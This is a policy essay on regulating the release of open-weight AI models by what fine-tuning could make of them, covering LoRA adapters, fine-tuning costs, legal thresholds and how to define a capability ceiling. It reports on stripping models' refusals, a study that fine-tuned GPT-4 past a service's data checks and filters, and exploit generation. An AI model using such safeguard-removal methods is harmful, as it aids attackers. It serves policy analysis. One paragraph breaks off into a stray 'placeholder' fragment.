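# Regulating the release of AI model weights by what fine-tuning could make of them

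## Open weights, adapters and the proposal to regulate release

A trained AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot consists of some code and a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the developer feeds the model text, and often images, and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model, copy it or train it further.

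An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People in AI governance disagree about whether the law should restrict such releases, because a downloader can retrain the model in private, often cheaply, for uses that its developer would have refused. One proposal would bar developers from publishing weights that somebody could plausibly turn into something too dangerous, even if the model seems harmless at release. Because weights published in one country can be downloaded in any other, some supporters want countries to adopt the rule together.

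### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Open-source software is code that anyone may read, change and pass on. "Open" covers less for AI models, because developers who publish a model's weights usually keep back the data and code that produced them. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild these models from scratch. This hardly affects the danger, because the weights are enough to repurpose a model. For that reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from a Brussels think tank, treats access to weights as the pressing matter for governance.

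The developer also loses the controls that come with running a model as a service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. The developer also loses the filters that screen requests and answers on a hosted service, because they sit outside the model and whoever runs a copy can leave them off. When the French developer Mistral released the weights of an improved Mistral Large 4 in the autumn of 2026, it told teams that host the model themselves to build their own protections, according to the Russian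 news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models in late 2026. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than 3 million of them, and Chinese families, including Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek, take most of the places on its popularity list, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of its flagship there in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Z.AI, also Chinese, publishes the GLM series. Outside China, the main publishers are Mistral, Nvidia with its Nemotron models, and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Amazon unveiled its first open-weight model in early December, which UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands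 lineup* presents as part of American efforts to win developers back from Chinese models. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their strongest models only through their own services, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and scaffolds

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so the result is as large as the original model. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, each retrained copy fills 350 gigabytes, and producing one takes about 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Microsoft, described low-rank adaptation, a now widely used method that needs much less memory and storage.

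Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₀ and passes on the result, W₀x. LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and adds a correction, so the layer computes W₀x + BAx. B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, but A and B together hold far fewer numbers. The narrow dimension they share is the rank, r. B starts as all zeros, so the model at first behaves as it did before, and training changes only A and B. The trained pair is called an adapter, and the original matrices are called the base weights.

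An adapter is much smaller than the matrix it modifies. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the example size in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B each hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% as many as the matrix. At two bytes a number, the matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and its adapter about a quarter of a megabyte.

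*LoTR* (2024) gives the general count for a square matrix of side n as 2nr numbers in place of n², where r is the adapter's rank, so an adapter grows in proportion to its rank. Rank 16 is an ordinary choice, since *PLoRA* (2025) gives 8 to 128 as the range people search. At rank 128, the adapter in the example would be 6.25% of the size of the matrix. Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4, with adapters on only two of the kinds of matrix in GPT-3, and the file to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

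The arithmetic does not guarantee that such a small correction will be enough. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task moves its weights in only a few independent directions, and their results are consistent with this. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, DeBERTa, a model with 1.5 billion weights, averaged 91.3 with an adapter of 4.7 million numbers and 91.1 with full fine-tuning. These tests are very different from designing a weapon or breaking into a network, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that hard tasks will need more trainable numbers.

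An adapter works only with the full base weights, which take up 350 gigabytes for GPT-3. A user can also add the adapter's update, BA, to the base weights, W₀, permanently. This produces an ordinary set of weights that is the same size and runs at the same speed as the original.

Training a small adapter can still take a lot of memory, because the machine must also hold the base model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, running it on a single machine with consumer graphics cards is practically impossible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, accordingly places the risk from the very largest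 open models mainly with well-resourced actors.

People can get more out of a model without changing its weights, for example by using a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. According to Moonshot's own figures, reproduced by IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 51.1% without tools and 70.0% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Elicitation is researchers' term for any effort to bring out the most a model can do, from careful prompting to further training. Someone who has downloaded the weights can combine a scaffold with fine-tuning, so an estimate of what a released model could do has to allow for both.

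### A rule on modifiers and a rule on release

One option for a state that fears dangerous modified models is to regulate everyone who modifies a model. Such a law might forbid training a model to develop certain abilities, or require anyone who does so to register, test the result and take responsibility for it. European rules already contain a version of this. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act treats a person who modifies a general-purpose model as its "provider" once the changes significantly alter its generality, its capabilities or the systemic risk it poses.

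Licences are a private form of the same idea. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro lets anyone modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model but places conditions on large commercial users, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Meta's licence for its open models went further and prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

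The alternative is to regulate the developer once, when it decides whether to publish a model's weights. Before publication, somebody would estimate the fine-tuned capability ceiling, which is roughly the most dangerous ability that others could plausibly give the model by modifying its weights. If the ceiling were above a limit fixed in advance, called the release threshold, the developer would have to keep the weights private.

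Tse and colleagues recommend something close to this as voluntary practice for developers. A company that hosts its own model can assess it as deployed, with monitoring in place. For an open model, they want the assessment to cover whatever a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning, and they would suspend any release that crosses a red line in a field such as cyber offence or biological threats. They reason that an open release reaches people with very different resources at once. Ordinary users rely on published tricks for getting round a model's refusals, skilled developers have one machine and free LoRA tools, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and a few actors have resources like those of the original developer. A capable team can also strip out the safeguards and republish the model for anybody to run.

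Mistral Large 4 makes the difference between the rules concrete. By Mistral's own account| placeholder

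## Why small fine-tunes are hard to police, and where rules on them could still work

The argument for regulating release depends on whether governments have a workable alternative. If they could find and supervise the people who modify open models, developers could keep publishing weights and the law could deal with misuse afterwards. Supporters of a release rule say this will not work because modifying a model is cheap and private, and a great many people can do it. They also say the developer's decision to publish is the last point where a single rule covers every later modification.

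### What an adapter run costs

Training an adapter for a small model can cost about $25 or less. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) priced a typical job on Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights, using 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. On Tinker, a service that fine-tunes open models for paying customers, the job cost $20 in early July 2026 and $22 after a price rise later that month. Huynh estimated that the same job would take less than four hours and cost about $4.55 on a single rented A100, a data-centre graphics card. He was writing for a company that rents out such cards, so the lower figure is a seller's estimate. He also cites a published tutorial in which training the same model on 7,244 examples took about three hours and cost about $25, including failed attempts.

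Fine-tuning bigger models costs more, but a private person can still afford it. At Tinker's rates after the July rise, 50 million training tokens on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 cost $242. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Thinking Machines, the company behind the service, ended its waiting list in December 2025. According to Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, anyone could then sign up and fine-tune Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights.

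Estimates of how many people modify models are rough. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, defines a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies a model that somebody else built, and puts their number in the thousands. It also notes that Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Less than two years later the site hosts more than 3 million. Uploads are a poor measure of how many people modify models, since one person can upload hundreds of files and others may keep their modified models private.

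Fine-tuning a small model privately leaves little for an inspector to find. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second home connection can download in just over twenty minutes. The owner can then train offline, hand copies to others on a memory stick and send the much smaller adapter through any file-sharing service. A four-hour job on an A100, which draws at most about 400 watts, uses roughly as much electricity as an evening on a powerful gaming computer.

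### The 2023 argument about falling costs

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, argued that more accessible fine-tuning would make the world more dangerous in two ways, one of which was that fine-tuning would get cheaper. Their example is a small non-state group that wants to carry out a chemical attack. What the group hopes to gain depends on its motives, which cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change, but the attack becomes easier if a fine-tuned model can coach the group through the difficult steps. States can also use cheap fine-tuning, for instance to monitor the group, which makes the attack harder again. Chan and colleagues judged that the net effect favours the attacker, so more groups would find an attack worth attempting. They allowed that better defences might still reduce the total harm. They did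 not think the models of 2023 were good enough to help with such an attack, and their argument was about later ones.

Chan and colleagues also worried that groups of people would learn to share the cost of training. Volunteers might train a model together over ordinary internet connections, or each might train one skill and then merge the results. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which training across a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. They feared that such groups would produce many more models that need testing for dangerous abilities. Thorough testing takes expert time and money, and a regulator would struggle to make a loose group do it, especially since its members may be anonymous.

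Since then, fine-tuning has become an ordinary commercial service, as they expected, although its price can rise as well as fall. Tinker's price rise in July 2026 added about 10% to its charge for training and about 50% to its charge for generating text. Reinforcement learning generates a lot of text, because the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. The strongest open models have also grown. The largest now have sixteen times as many weights as GPT-3, so they need more memory, even though processing each token now costs less.

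Customers now share the cost of fine-tuning in a way that is easier to oversee than Chan and colleagues feared. A company keeps one copy of the base weights in memory and trains many customers' adapters on top of it, so each customer pays for only a small share of the hardware. Huynh says this is why Tinker offers adapters but not full fine-tuning. The customers don't know one another, but the company has their payment details and processes their training data.

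### What it takes to adapt a model of 2.8 trillion weights

Cheap adapter runs on small models do not show that anyone can adapt the most capable open ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, and The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026) described it as the world's largest open-weight model, free to download and fine-tune. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights sit in many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, processing a token uses 16 of the 896 experts and only 104 billion weights in total. This keeps the computation modest for a model of this size, but the machine must still keep all 2.8 trillion weights ready, so memory is the main obstacle.

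The table gives the memory K3 would need and the smallest number of Nvidia H200 cards, at 141 gigabytes each, that could supply it. The last row applies GPT-3's ratio of 1.2 terabytes per 175 billion weights to K3.

| What the machine holds | Memory | H200 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to about 2.5 bits each | 0.9 TB | 7 |
| Weights as released, at about 4 bits each | 1.4 TB | 10 |
| Weights at two bytes each | 5.6 TB | 40 |
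| Everything needed for full fine-tuning | 19 TB | 137 |

These are minimums, since training an adapter also takes working memory, but one large server can hold the released weights. Dell lists its XE9780, whose eight B300 cards have about 2.3 terabytes of memory between them, as compatible with K3. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more of these chips, called accelerators, but for serving the model efficiently to many users. Renting 64 A100s for twelve hours would cost about $1,000 at the $1.30 an hour that Huynh gives, and the newer cards that suit K3 rent for more. Full fine-tuning needs at least about 137 H200s, so it is a job for a company, a state or a well-funded laboratory.

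People do train adapters on K3. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops software for running large models, reported a twelve-hour reinforcement-learning run on the released 4-bit weights. It raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, from 13 of 30 problems (43.3%) to 23 (76.7%). The run shows that the method works at this scale, but it is weaker evidence of how much ability an adapter can add. K3 answers 93.5% of graduate-level science questions correctly in Moonshot's tests, so it should start well above 43% on a school competition. Some of the gain probably came from recovering ability that the test conditions had suppressed.

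An adapter for a mixture-of-experts model can be far larger than the quarter of a megabyte that a single small matrix needs. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared places to attach an adapter in three models with 20 to 30 billion weights. They trained each model on mathematics problems and on sorting user requests by purpose. With a similar number of trainable weights, adapting only the experts gave an average score of 68.6%, while adapting only the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another, gave 61.7%. With an adapter on each matrix inside the experts, rank 1 did nearly as well as rank 2, at 68.5% against 69.1%.

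If each of K3's experts has three matrices, as is usual for this design, applying that recipe means adapting 247,296 of them across 92 layers of 896 experts. Each matrix is 3,584 by 3,072, so together they would hold 2.72 trillion weights, which is consistent with the model's total of 2.8 trillion. A rank-1 adapter stores 3,584 + 3,072 = 6,656 numbers for each matrix, or 1.65 billion in all, which is 3.3 gigabytes at two bytes a number. At rank 32, Tinker's default, the file would be about 105 gigabytes. An adapter that skips the experts can be much smaller. Adapting four square matrices of side 7,168 in each of K3's 93 layers at rank 16 would need about 170 megabytes. Over a 100-megabit connection, the 3.3-gigabyte file downloads in under five minutes, while the 1.4 terabytes of base weights take about 31 hours.

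Renting by the token avoids the memory problem. Fireworks AI's *Make Kimi K3 Yours* offers adapter training on K3 over a shared pool of graphics cards. The company quotes about $65 for a small reinforcement-learning run of 860,000 training tokens, finished in 30 to 60 minutes, but does not say the price applies to K3. In one demonstration, K3 had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and within about ten training steps it went from roughly 80% of the available reward to nearly all of it. Fireworks AI recommends adapters for teaching a model a behaviour or a way of combining skills it already has, and full fine-tuning for a broad or new domain. The advice is probably sincere, since the company sells both. But its demonstrations were a number puzzle and a simple grid game, which are weak evidence on whether an adapter could supply missing knowledge in a field with dangerous uses, such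 as virology.

A model's size also protects less than it appears to, because smaller open models are catching up. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a paper on a new family of open models, reports that a model with 375 billion weights, 23 billion active for each token, came first or second among the open models it was compared with on most tests of coding and multi-step tool use. At 4 bits a weight, that model needs about 190 gigabytes, which two H200 cards can hold. The developers produced these results themselves, and they concede a wide gap in advanced scientific reasoning. That gap would matter less to someone interested in cyber offence than to someone interested in biology.

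### Companies that the law can reach

People who adapt the largest models usually depend on a company, and governments already regulate companies. Fireworks AI, for instance, gives access to K3 training on request. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers that offer fine-tuning on their own models to check who their customers are, watch for training data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. The same duties would suit services that fine-tune other developers' models.

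Such screening would miss skilled customers. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, getting past both the inspection of the training data and the filters on requests and answers. They also cite evidence that harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, which makes it harder to tell an attack from a mistake. Customers turned away by every service could still rent hardware directly or use a smaller model at home.

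Rules could also apply to hosting sites, where one person can share a modified model with everyone else. QuantTrio, a third party, compressed K3's experts to about 2.5 bits a weight so that the model runs on one server with eight H200 cards, and published the result as *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*. Someone who had removed a model's refusals could publish it in the same way. Supporters of a release rule see this as a reason to doubt that policing the people who modify models can succeed, since a government would have to stop every capable person, and one failure would supply thousands of people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

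Publishing a modified model on a popular site is a public act, so a state can order the site to remove the file or prosecute whoever uploaded it. Users without the skill to modify a model depend on such uploads, so removing them would make casual misuse harder. Large files are also expensive to store. QuantTrio asks for donations on its page and calls storage on Hugging Face the main bottleneck for models of this size. But adapters of a few gigabytes don't have this problem, and a determined group with one competent member does not need the site. A law on publication would therefore reduce the number of casual misusers much more than the number of serious ones.

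Rules on fine-tunes work best where the modified model has no legitimate use. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, as Williams and colleagues described it in March 2025, would make it an offence to deal in AI models optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse. A prosecutor would not have to measure how capable such a model is, because the offence depends on what the model is optimised to do. This approach is harder to apply to cyber security, because a model that a security firm fine-tunes to find weaknesses in its clients' software would help an intruder just as much.

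### What existing thresholds would catch

Laws that cover modifiers more generally have mostly set their thresholds by computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token. An adapter run on K3, which has 104 billion active weights, would therefore take 6 × 104 billion × 50 million, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, for 50 million tokens. An H200 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so one card at full speed would need about nine hours. One card cannot hold the model, but ten could in principle finish in an hour.

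The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models and recognises that modifying a model can produce a new one. When Williams and colleagues were writing, it was still unclear when a modifier became a provider, and the EU's AI Office had indicated that it expected very few to qualify. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines under which a modifier becomes a provider after using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research in which fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. That is less than a thirtieth of the threshold, and a small adapter run uses far less. Under this test, someone who used an adapter to turn an open model towards weapons work would take on none of a provider's duties.

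California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold for fine-tuned versions of the largest models. That threshold was also based on computing power, and it was far above any run described here. The bill targeted companies that spend heavily on improving somebody else's frontier model, and it would not have covered an individual who spent $242 on Tinker.

A draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2025 is much stricter. MIRI wants states to halt the race towards superhuman AI, and the draft caps the computing power for post-training (any training after the main run) as well as for the main run. An adapter run of 50 million tokens would still be well under the post-training cap. This is understandable in a treaty mainly aimed at the creation of more powerful systems, but it means that even one of the most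 restrictive proposals would leave small modifications of existing models alone.

Lowering these limits until they caught adapter runs would create a different problem. Williams and colleagues say that a criterion for deciding which modifiers to regulate should track risk well, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. Computing power is easy to measure at a cloud company, which already records it, but it tracks risk badly at this scale. Chan and colleagues count teaching a model a minority language among the benefits of cheap fine-tuning, and an adapter that does this may use exactly as much computing power as one that helps an attacker. The measure is also easy to game, since a modifier can split a large job into several small ones and merge the results. A limit of 10¹⁹ operations would require inspectors to track what individual graphics cards do overnight, in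 private offices and homes as well as data centres.

### What broader rules on modifiers would cost

Governments could instead apply the duty to anyone with reason to believe that their modification raises risk to an unacceptable level, a general criterion that Williams and colleagues discuss. The law would then cover an adapter trained for weapons work, however little computing the training took. The rule would be hard to enforce because the authorities would have to learn that the adapter existed, and the people most likely to build one would be unlikely to report it. It would still be useful for prosecuting someone after other evidence had come to light.

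Possible duties for modifiers whom the authorities can identify include registering, updating documentation, testing for dangerous abilities, adding safeguards and reporting incidents. Williams and colleagues see several benefits in such duties. Regulators could act directly against a risky modification, well-meaning firms would know their legal duties, and a register would show how large the field is. The burden would fall hardest on small companies, which may leave the market, or ignore the law if they think enforcement unlikely. Regulators would need more staff to supervise more firms, and there may be too few specialists to prepare and check the detailed safety arguments that a strict regime would require. Many modifiers also know little about how the original developer built the model, so they may be unable to find a danger they have introduced. In 2025, Williams and colleagues found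 surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, though it is difficult to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

They conclude that governments should begin with voluntary guidance, require original developers to reduce the risks from later modification, and keep narrower rules on modifiers in reserve. Their examples of how developers might reduce these risks include monitoring how customers fine-tune the model, limiting the changes they may make and vetting them beforehand. These measures work only when people use the model through a service the developer runs, so they stop working once the weights are public. Research may eventually change this. In 2023, Chan and colleagues cited a proof of concept for models that resist fine-tuning towards a chosen harmful task, but described such work as early.

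A developer that publishes weights can still set licence conditions and share information with users, but neither would stop somebody acting in bad faith, as the alleged military use of Meta's models suggests. Two measures listed by Williams and colleagues still work: testing in advance whether modifications could make the model dangerous, and leaving a buffer in the safety requirements for modifications that people are likely to make. For open models, their advice to regulate the original developer therefore means, in practice, a check before release. This is good evidence that publication is the last point of general control, and it comes from researchers who were not arguing for a ban on open weights.

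### Weights that are already public

That point of control has already passed for every model on Hugging Face. An agreement signed next year could stop new releases, but it could not recall the copies of K3, GLM-5.2 or the K2-Horizon models that people have downloaded since the summer. States could order sites to take the files down, which would make the larger ones harder to find, but any company or government with a copy could keep using it. No release rule can therefore bring the danger from open models below the level set by these models' fine-tuned capability ceilings.

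Openly available weights are already highly capable in some fields. Moonshot concedes that K3 trails the best closed models of the summer, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in overall performance. But on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well a model carries out tasks at a computer's command line, Moonshot reports 88.3% for K3 and 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with a suitable server can use K3's weights, and anyone with two good graphics cards can use those of *K2-Horizon*, a somewhat weaker but much smaller model.

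The floor also moves after release, because people keep finding better ways to use old weights. Li and colleagues published their recipe for adapting mixture-of-experts models in October 2026 and tried it on models including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from the previous year. Williams and colleagues cite a survey of techniques applied after training, such as tools, better prompting and fine-tuning. Most of these improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in the original training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Cheaper hardware adds to the effect, since a model that needs an expensive server in 2026 may run on much more common equipment a few years later. Defenders can use the same weights and techniques, so the harm people do with a published model may not rise as fast as its abilities, and could even fall where defenders repair weaknesses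 faster than attackers find them.

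## What the fine-tuned capability ceiling means

A release rule has to judge a model by what people could later make of it, so it needs an exact definition of the ceiling. The definition has to specify who the attacker is and what test the modified model must face. "The most dangerous ability that others could plausibly give the model" is too loose, because two careful evaluators could examine the same weights and reach very different answers if one pictured a student with a gaming computer and the other an intelligence agency.

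### The definition, term by term

Let W be the base weights. Let m be a modification, which here covers anything a person does to turn the download into a working system, from training an adapter to writing better prompts or adding tools. M(B, t) is the set of all modifications that an actor with budget B could finish by time t, and S is the finished system's score on a stated set of dangerous tasks. The fine-tuned capability ceiling is

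C(W; B, t) = max S(m(W)), over all m in M(B, t).

The fine-tuned capability ceiling is the highest score that anyone with a given budget could get out of a given set of weights by a given date. The date matters because methods improve and prices fall, so the same budget buys more each year.

The score S needs a separate set of tasks for each dangerous field, because an average over cyber offence and biology would let a weak result in one hide a strong result in the other. Evaluators also rarely test the harmful act itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, describes most of its tests as harmless stand-ins for the steps where an attacker would get stuck.

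The definition also has to specify how many tries the system gets. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open model, on flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs code from web pages. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model produced a complete exploit, meaning a working attack on the flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts, or about one in eight. If every try on a given flaw had an independent one-in-eight chance of success, ten tries would produce at least one success about 74% of the time. An attacker working on a private copy of the software can keep trying for as long as the budget lasts, so the score should account for repeated tries.

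The budget B lists money, computing power, data, skill and working time separately because money does not buy all of the others. Casper and colleagues note that researchers who test modified models have no common unit of effort, and count tokens, training steps or computing power. The choice of unit can make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Casper and colleagues point out that an attack of thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Dollars and days are better units for a rule, with a separate statement of the data and skills that the actor has.

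The ceiling is hard to measure because it is the maximum over every affordable modification, and an evaluator can try only some of them. The best result is a lower bound, since someone else may find a better modification. This is true even of tests on deliberately modified models, which Tse and colleagues describe as giving upper bounds on what outsiders could extract.

Cursor, which sells an AI coding assistant, built Composer 2 and then Composer 2.5 on the same open weights, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the newer model 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 61.7% for the older one, and 63.2% on the company's own set of harder coding tasks, compared with 52.2%. Composer 2 was therefore not the limit of what Kimi K2.5 could become, although Cursor also spent more on the second model.

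### What evaluators often measure instead

Most published safety tests measure a model as released. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, is a careful example. Concordia AI tested the model with and without added guardrails and tried to break its safeguards. It concluded that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open models in all five fields it examined, and that the model could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. But Concordia AI tested the model through a black-box connection, sending text and reading the replies, so these findings describe the released weights. Fine-tuning might make the model more capable, and the ranking could change if some models gain more from it than others.

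Refusals can make the released model's score misleadingly low. On one set of biology questions, Wallace and colleagues recorded a score of zero for gpt-oss-120b as released because it declined to answer. Removing refusals takes few resources and is common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals in GLM-5.3 and found that the model still did most of its normal tasks. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.AI, and has an interest in the result, but it fits what others have found. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model with working safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger.

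Removing a model's refusals reveals abilities it already gained in its original training. Fine-tuning can also add abilities, for instance by training the model on thousands of worked problems in one field. A model that never refuses a question may therefore still be well below its ceiling.

An evaluator who adds good prompts and a scaffold to the released model gets closer to the ceiling, but misses the gain from training the model to use the scaffold's tools. Cursor trains its coding model in the same scaffold its customers use, so that the model learns to work with those tools (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). An evaluator who tests a scaffold and a fine-tune separately and reports the better result may underestimate what they achieve together.

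All of these count as modifications under the formula, or as the case of no modification. The ceiling is therefore at least as high as the capability each one produces, provided the budget covers the work. A new model trained from scratch is not a modification, because it uses none of the released weights, and its capabilities are attributed to its own developer. However, the line between heavy modification and a new model is hard to draw and depends on the budget.

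### Why "plausibly" carries the definition

If the budget is unlimited, the modifications include replacing W with any other weights V of the same size and arrangement, since adding V − W to W gives V. The ceiling is then the best score that any weights of that shape could reach, and it no longer depends on W. An untrained model filled with random numbers would have the same ceiling as Kimi K3 if the two had the same shape. A regulator who asked what the weights could become "in principle" would therefore learn something about the size of the model but nothing about the danger of publishing these particular weights.

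At a budget of zero, the ceiling is roughly what a person gets from the released model with free software and published prompts. As the budget grows, the score climbs without an obvious stopping point. Cursor's engineers tested this by training a smaller open model from Alibaba further on code, using three different amounts of computing power, and then giving each version the same reinforcement learning. The better a version had become at predicting code, the higher it scored afterwards. An evaluator can't tell from the weights where to stop spending, so the limit has to come from a judgement about attackers.

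Researchers who design safeguards make different assumptions about an attacker's resources. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers only attackers with materially fewer resources than the original training took, because an attacker with far more could train a separate harmful model or heavily rework another. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) lets the attacker choose the data, the training method and the number of updates. The same safeguard could hold under the limits in *Gradient Immunity* but fail against an attacker who keeps training. Both results would be correct, but a reader would need to know what resources each test assumed to use them.

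Cursor's example complicates the argument that rich actors don't need released weights. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a company vice-president as saying that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used for Composer 2, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%, nearly six times the base model's. A company that could pay for this much training could presumably have paid for the computing behind a comparable base model, yet it started from Moonshot's. Published weights also save spending on research staff, data preparation and failed experiments, which an estimate of the cost of doing without them should include.

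### Whose budget to use

The table sets out the four types of actor that Tse and colleagues distinguish, with what each could probably make without help.

| Actor | Means | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Ready-made software and published ways round refusals | The released model with better prompts |
| Skilled developers | One machine, free tools for LoRA and model editing | A model without refusals, or with a narrow new skill |
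| Professional teams | Engineers who can retrain all the weights and build agents | Added ability in a whole field, with a scaffold to match |
| Well-resourced actors | Money, hardware, expertise and private data like a developer's | A heavily retrained model, or a new one |

The fine-tuning budget of ordinary users is a poor basis for a rule, even though they are the largest group, because they can download what stronger actors have made. Their ceiling is therefore at least as high as that of the strongest actor willing to publish. The same reasoning rules out the budget of a skilled developer working alone.

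Anyone who downloads a modified model still needs the hardware to run it, and that cost is separate from the cost of modifying the model. K3's released weights fill a large server, so a published adapter would help a criminal group with rented hardware much more than a person with a laptop. An adapter for a model with 8 billion weights would help both almost equally.

The choice is therefore between professional teams and well-resourced actors. Tse and colleagues cautiously choose the well-resourced actor, but for the best-resourced of these, the estimate has the same problem as one that assumes an unlimited budget. A state that could train an equally capable model would have nearly the same ceiling whether or not a developer published, so an estimate based on its budget is of little use for judging the release. Such a state also has reasons to keep an effective cyber weapon to itself, although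 it might hand one to an allied group.

The most informative fine-tuning budget is the largest one at which the actor still depends on the released weights. In practice, this means the budget of a well-funded professional team or other actor that could not build a comparable model. For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose an attacker with millions of dollars for computing but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The budget is higher for a frontier model, which few can reproduce, than for a small one that many laboratories could train.

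### Hard cases

Even with a budget, the formula needs to be changed to handle merging, which combines the weights of two models, most simply by averaging them. Casper and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both list merging among the modifications that an evaluation should cover. If V is the second model's weights and a is the share given to the base, the merged weights are aW + (1 − a)V. The formula allows a = 0, which gives V itself. Taken literally, it therefore gives every weak model a ceiling at least as high as that of the strongest public model of the same shape.

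Testing the other ingredients without the base weights solves this problem. If the second model, modified with the same budget, does as well as the merged model, the result does not count toward the base's ceiling. Suppose the base can reach 40 on some test, the second model 60 and the merged model 75. The 75 counts toward the base's ceiling because it took both models. It also counts toward the second model's ceiling, since ceilings do not divide a result between models. This check covers only the ingredients the modifier used. Measuring the danger that a release adds requires a separate comparison with everything else on the market.

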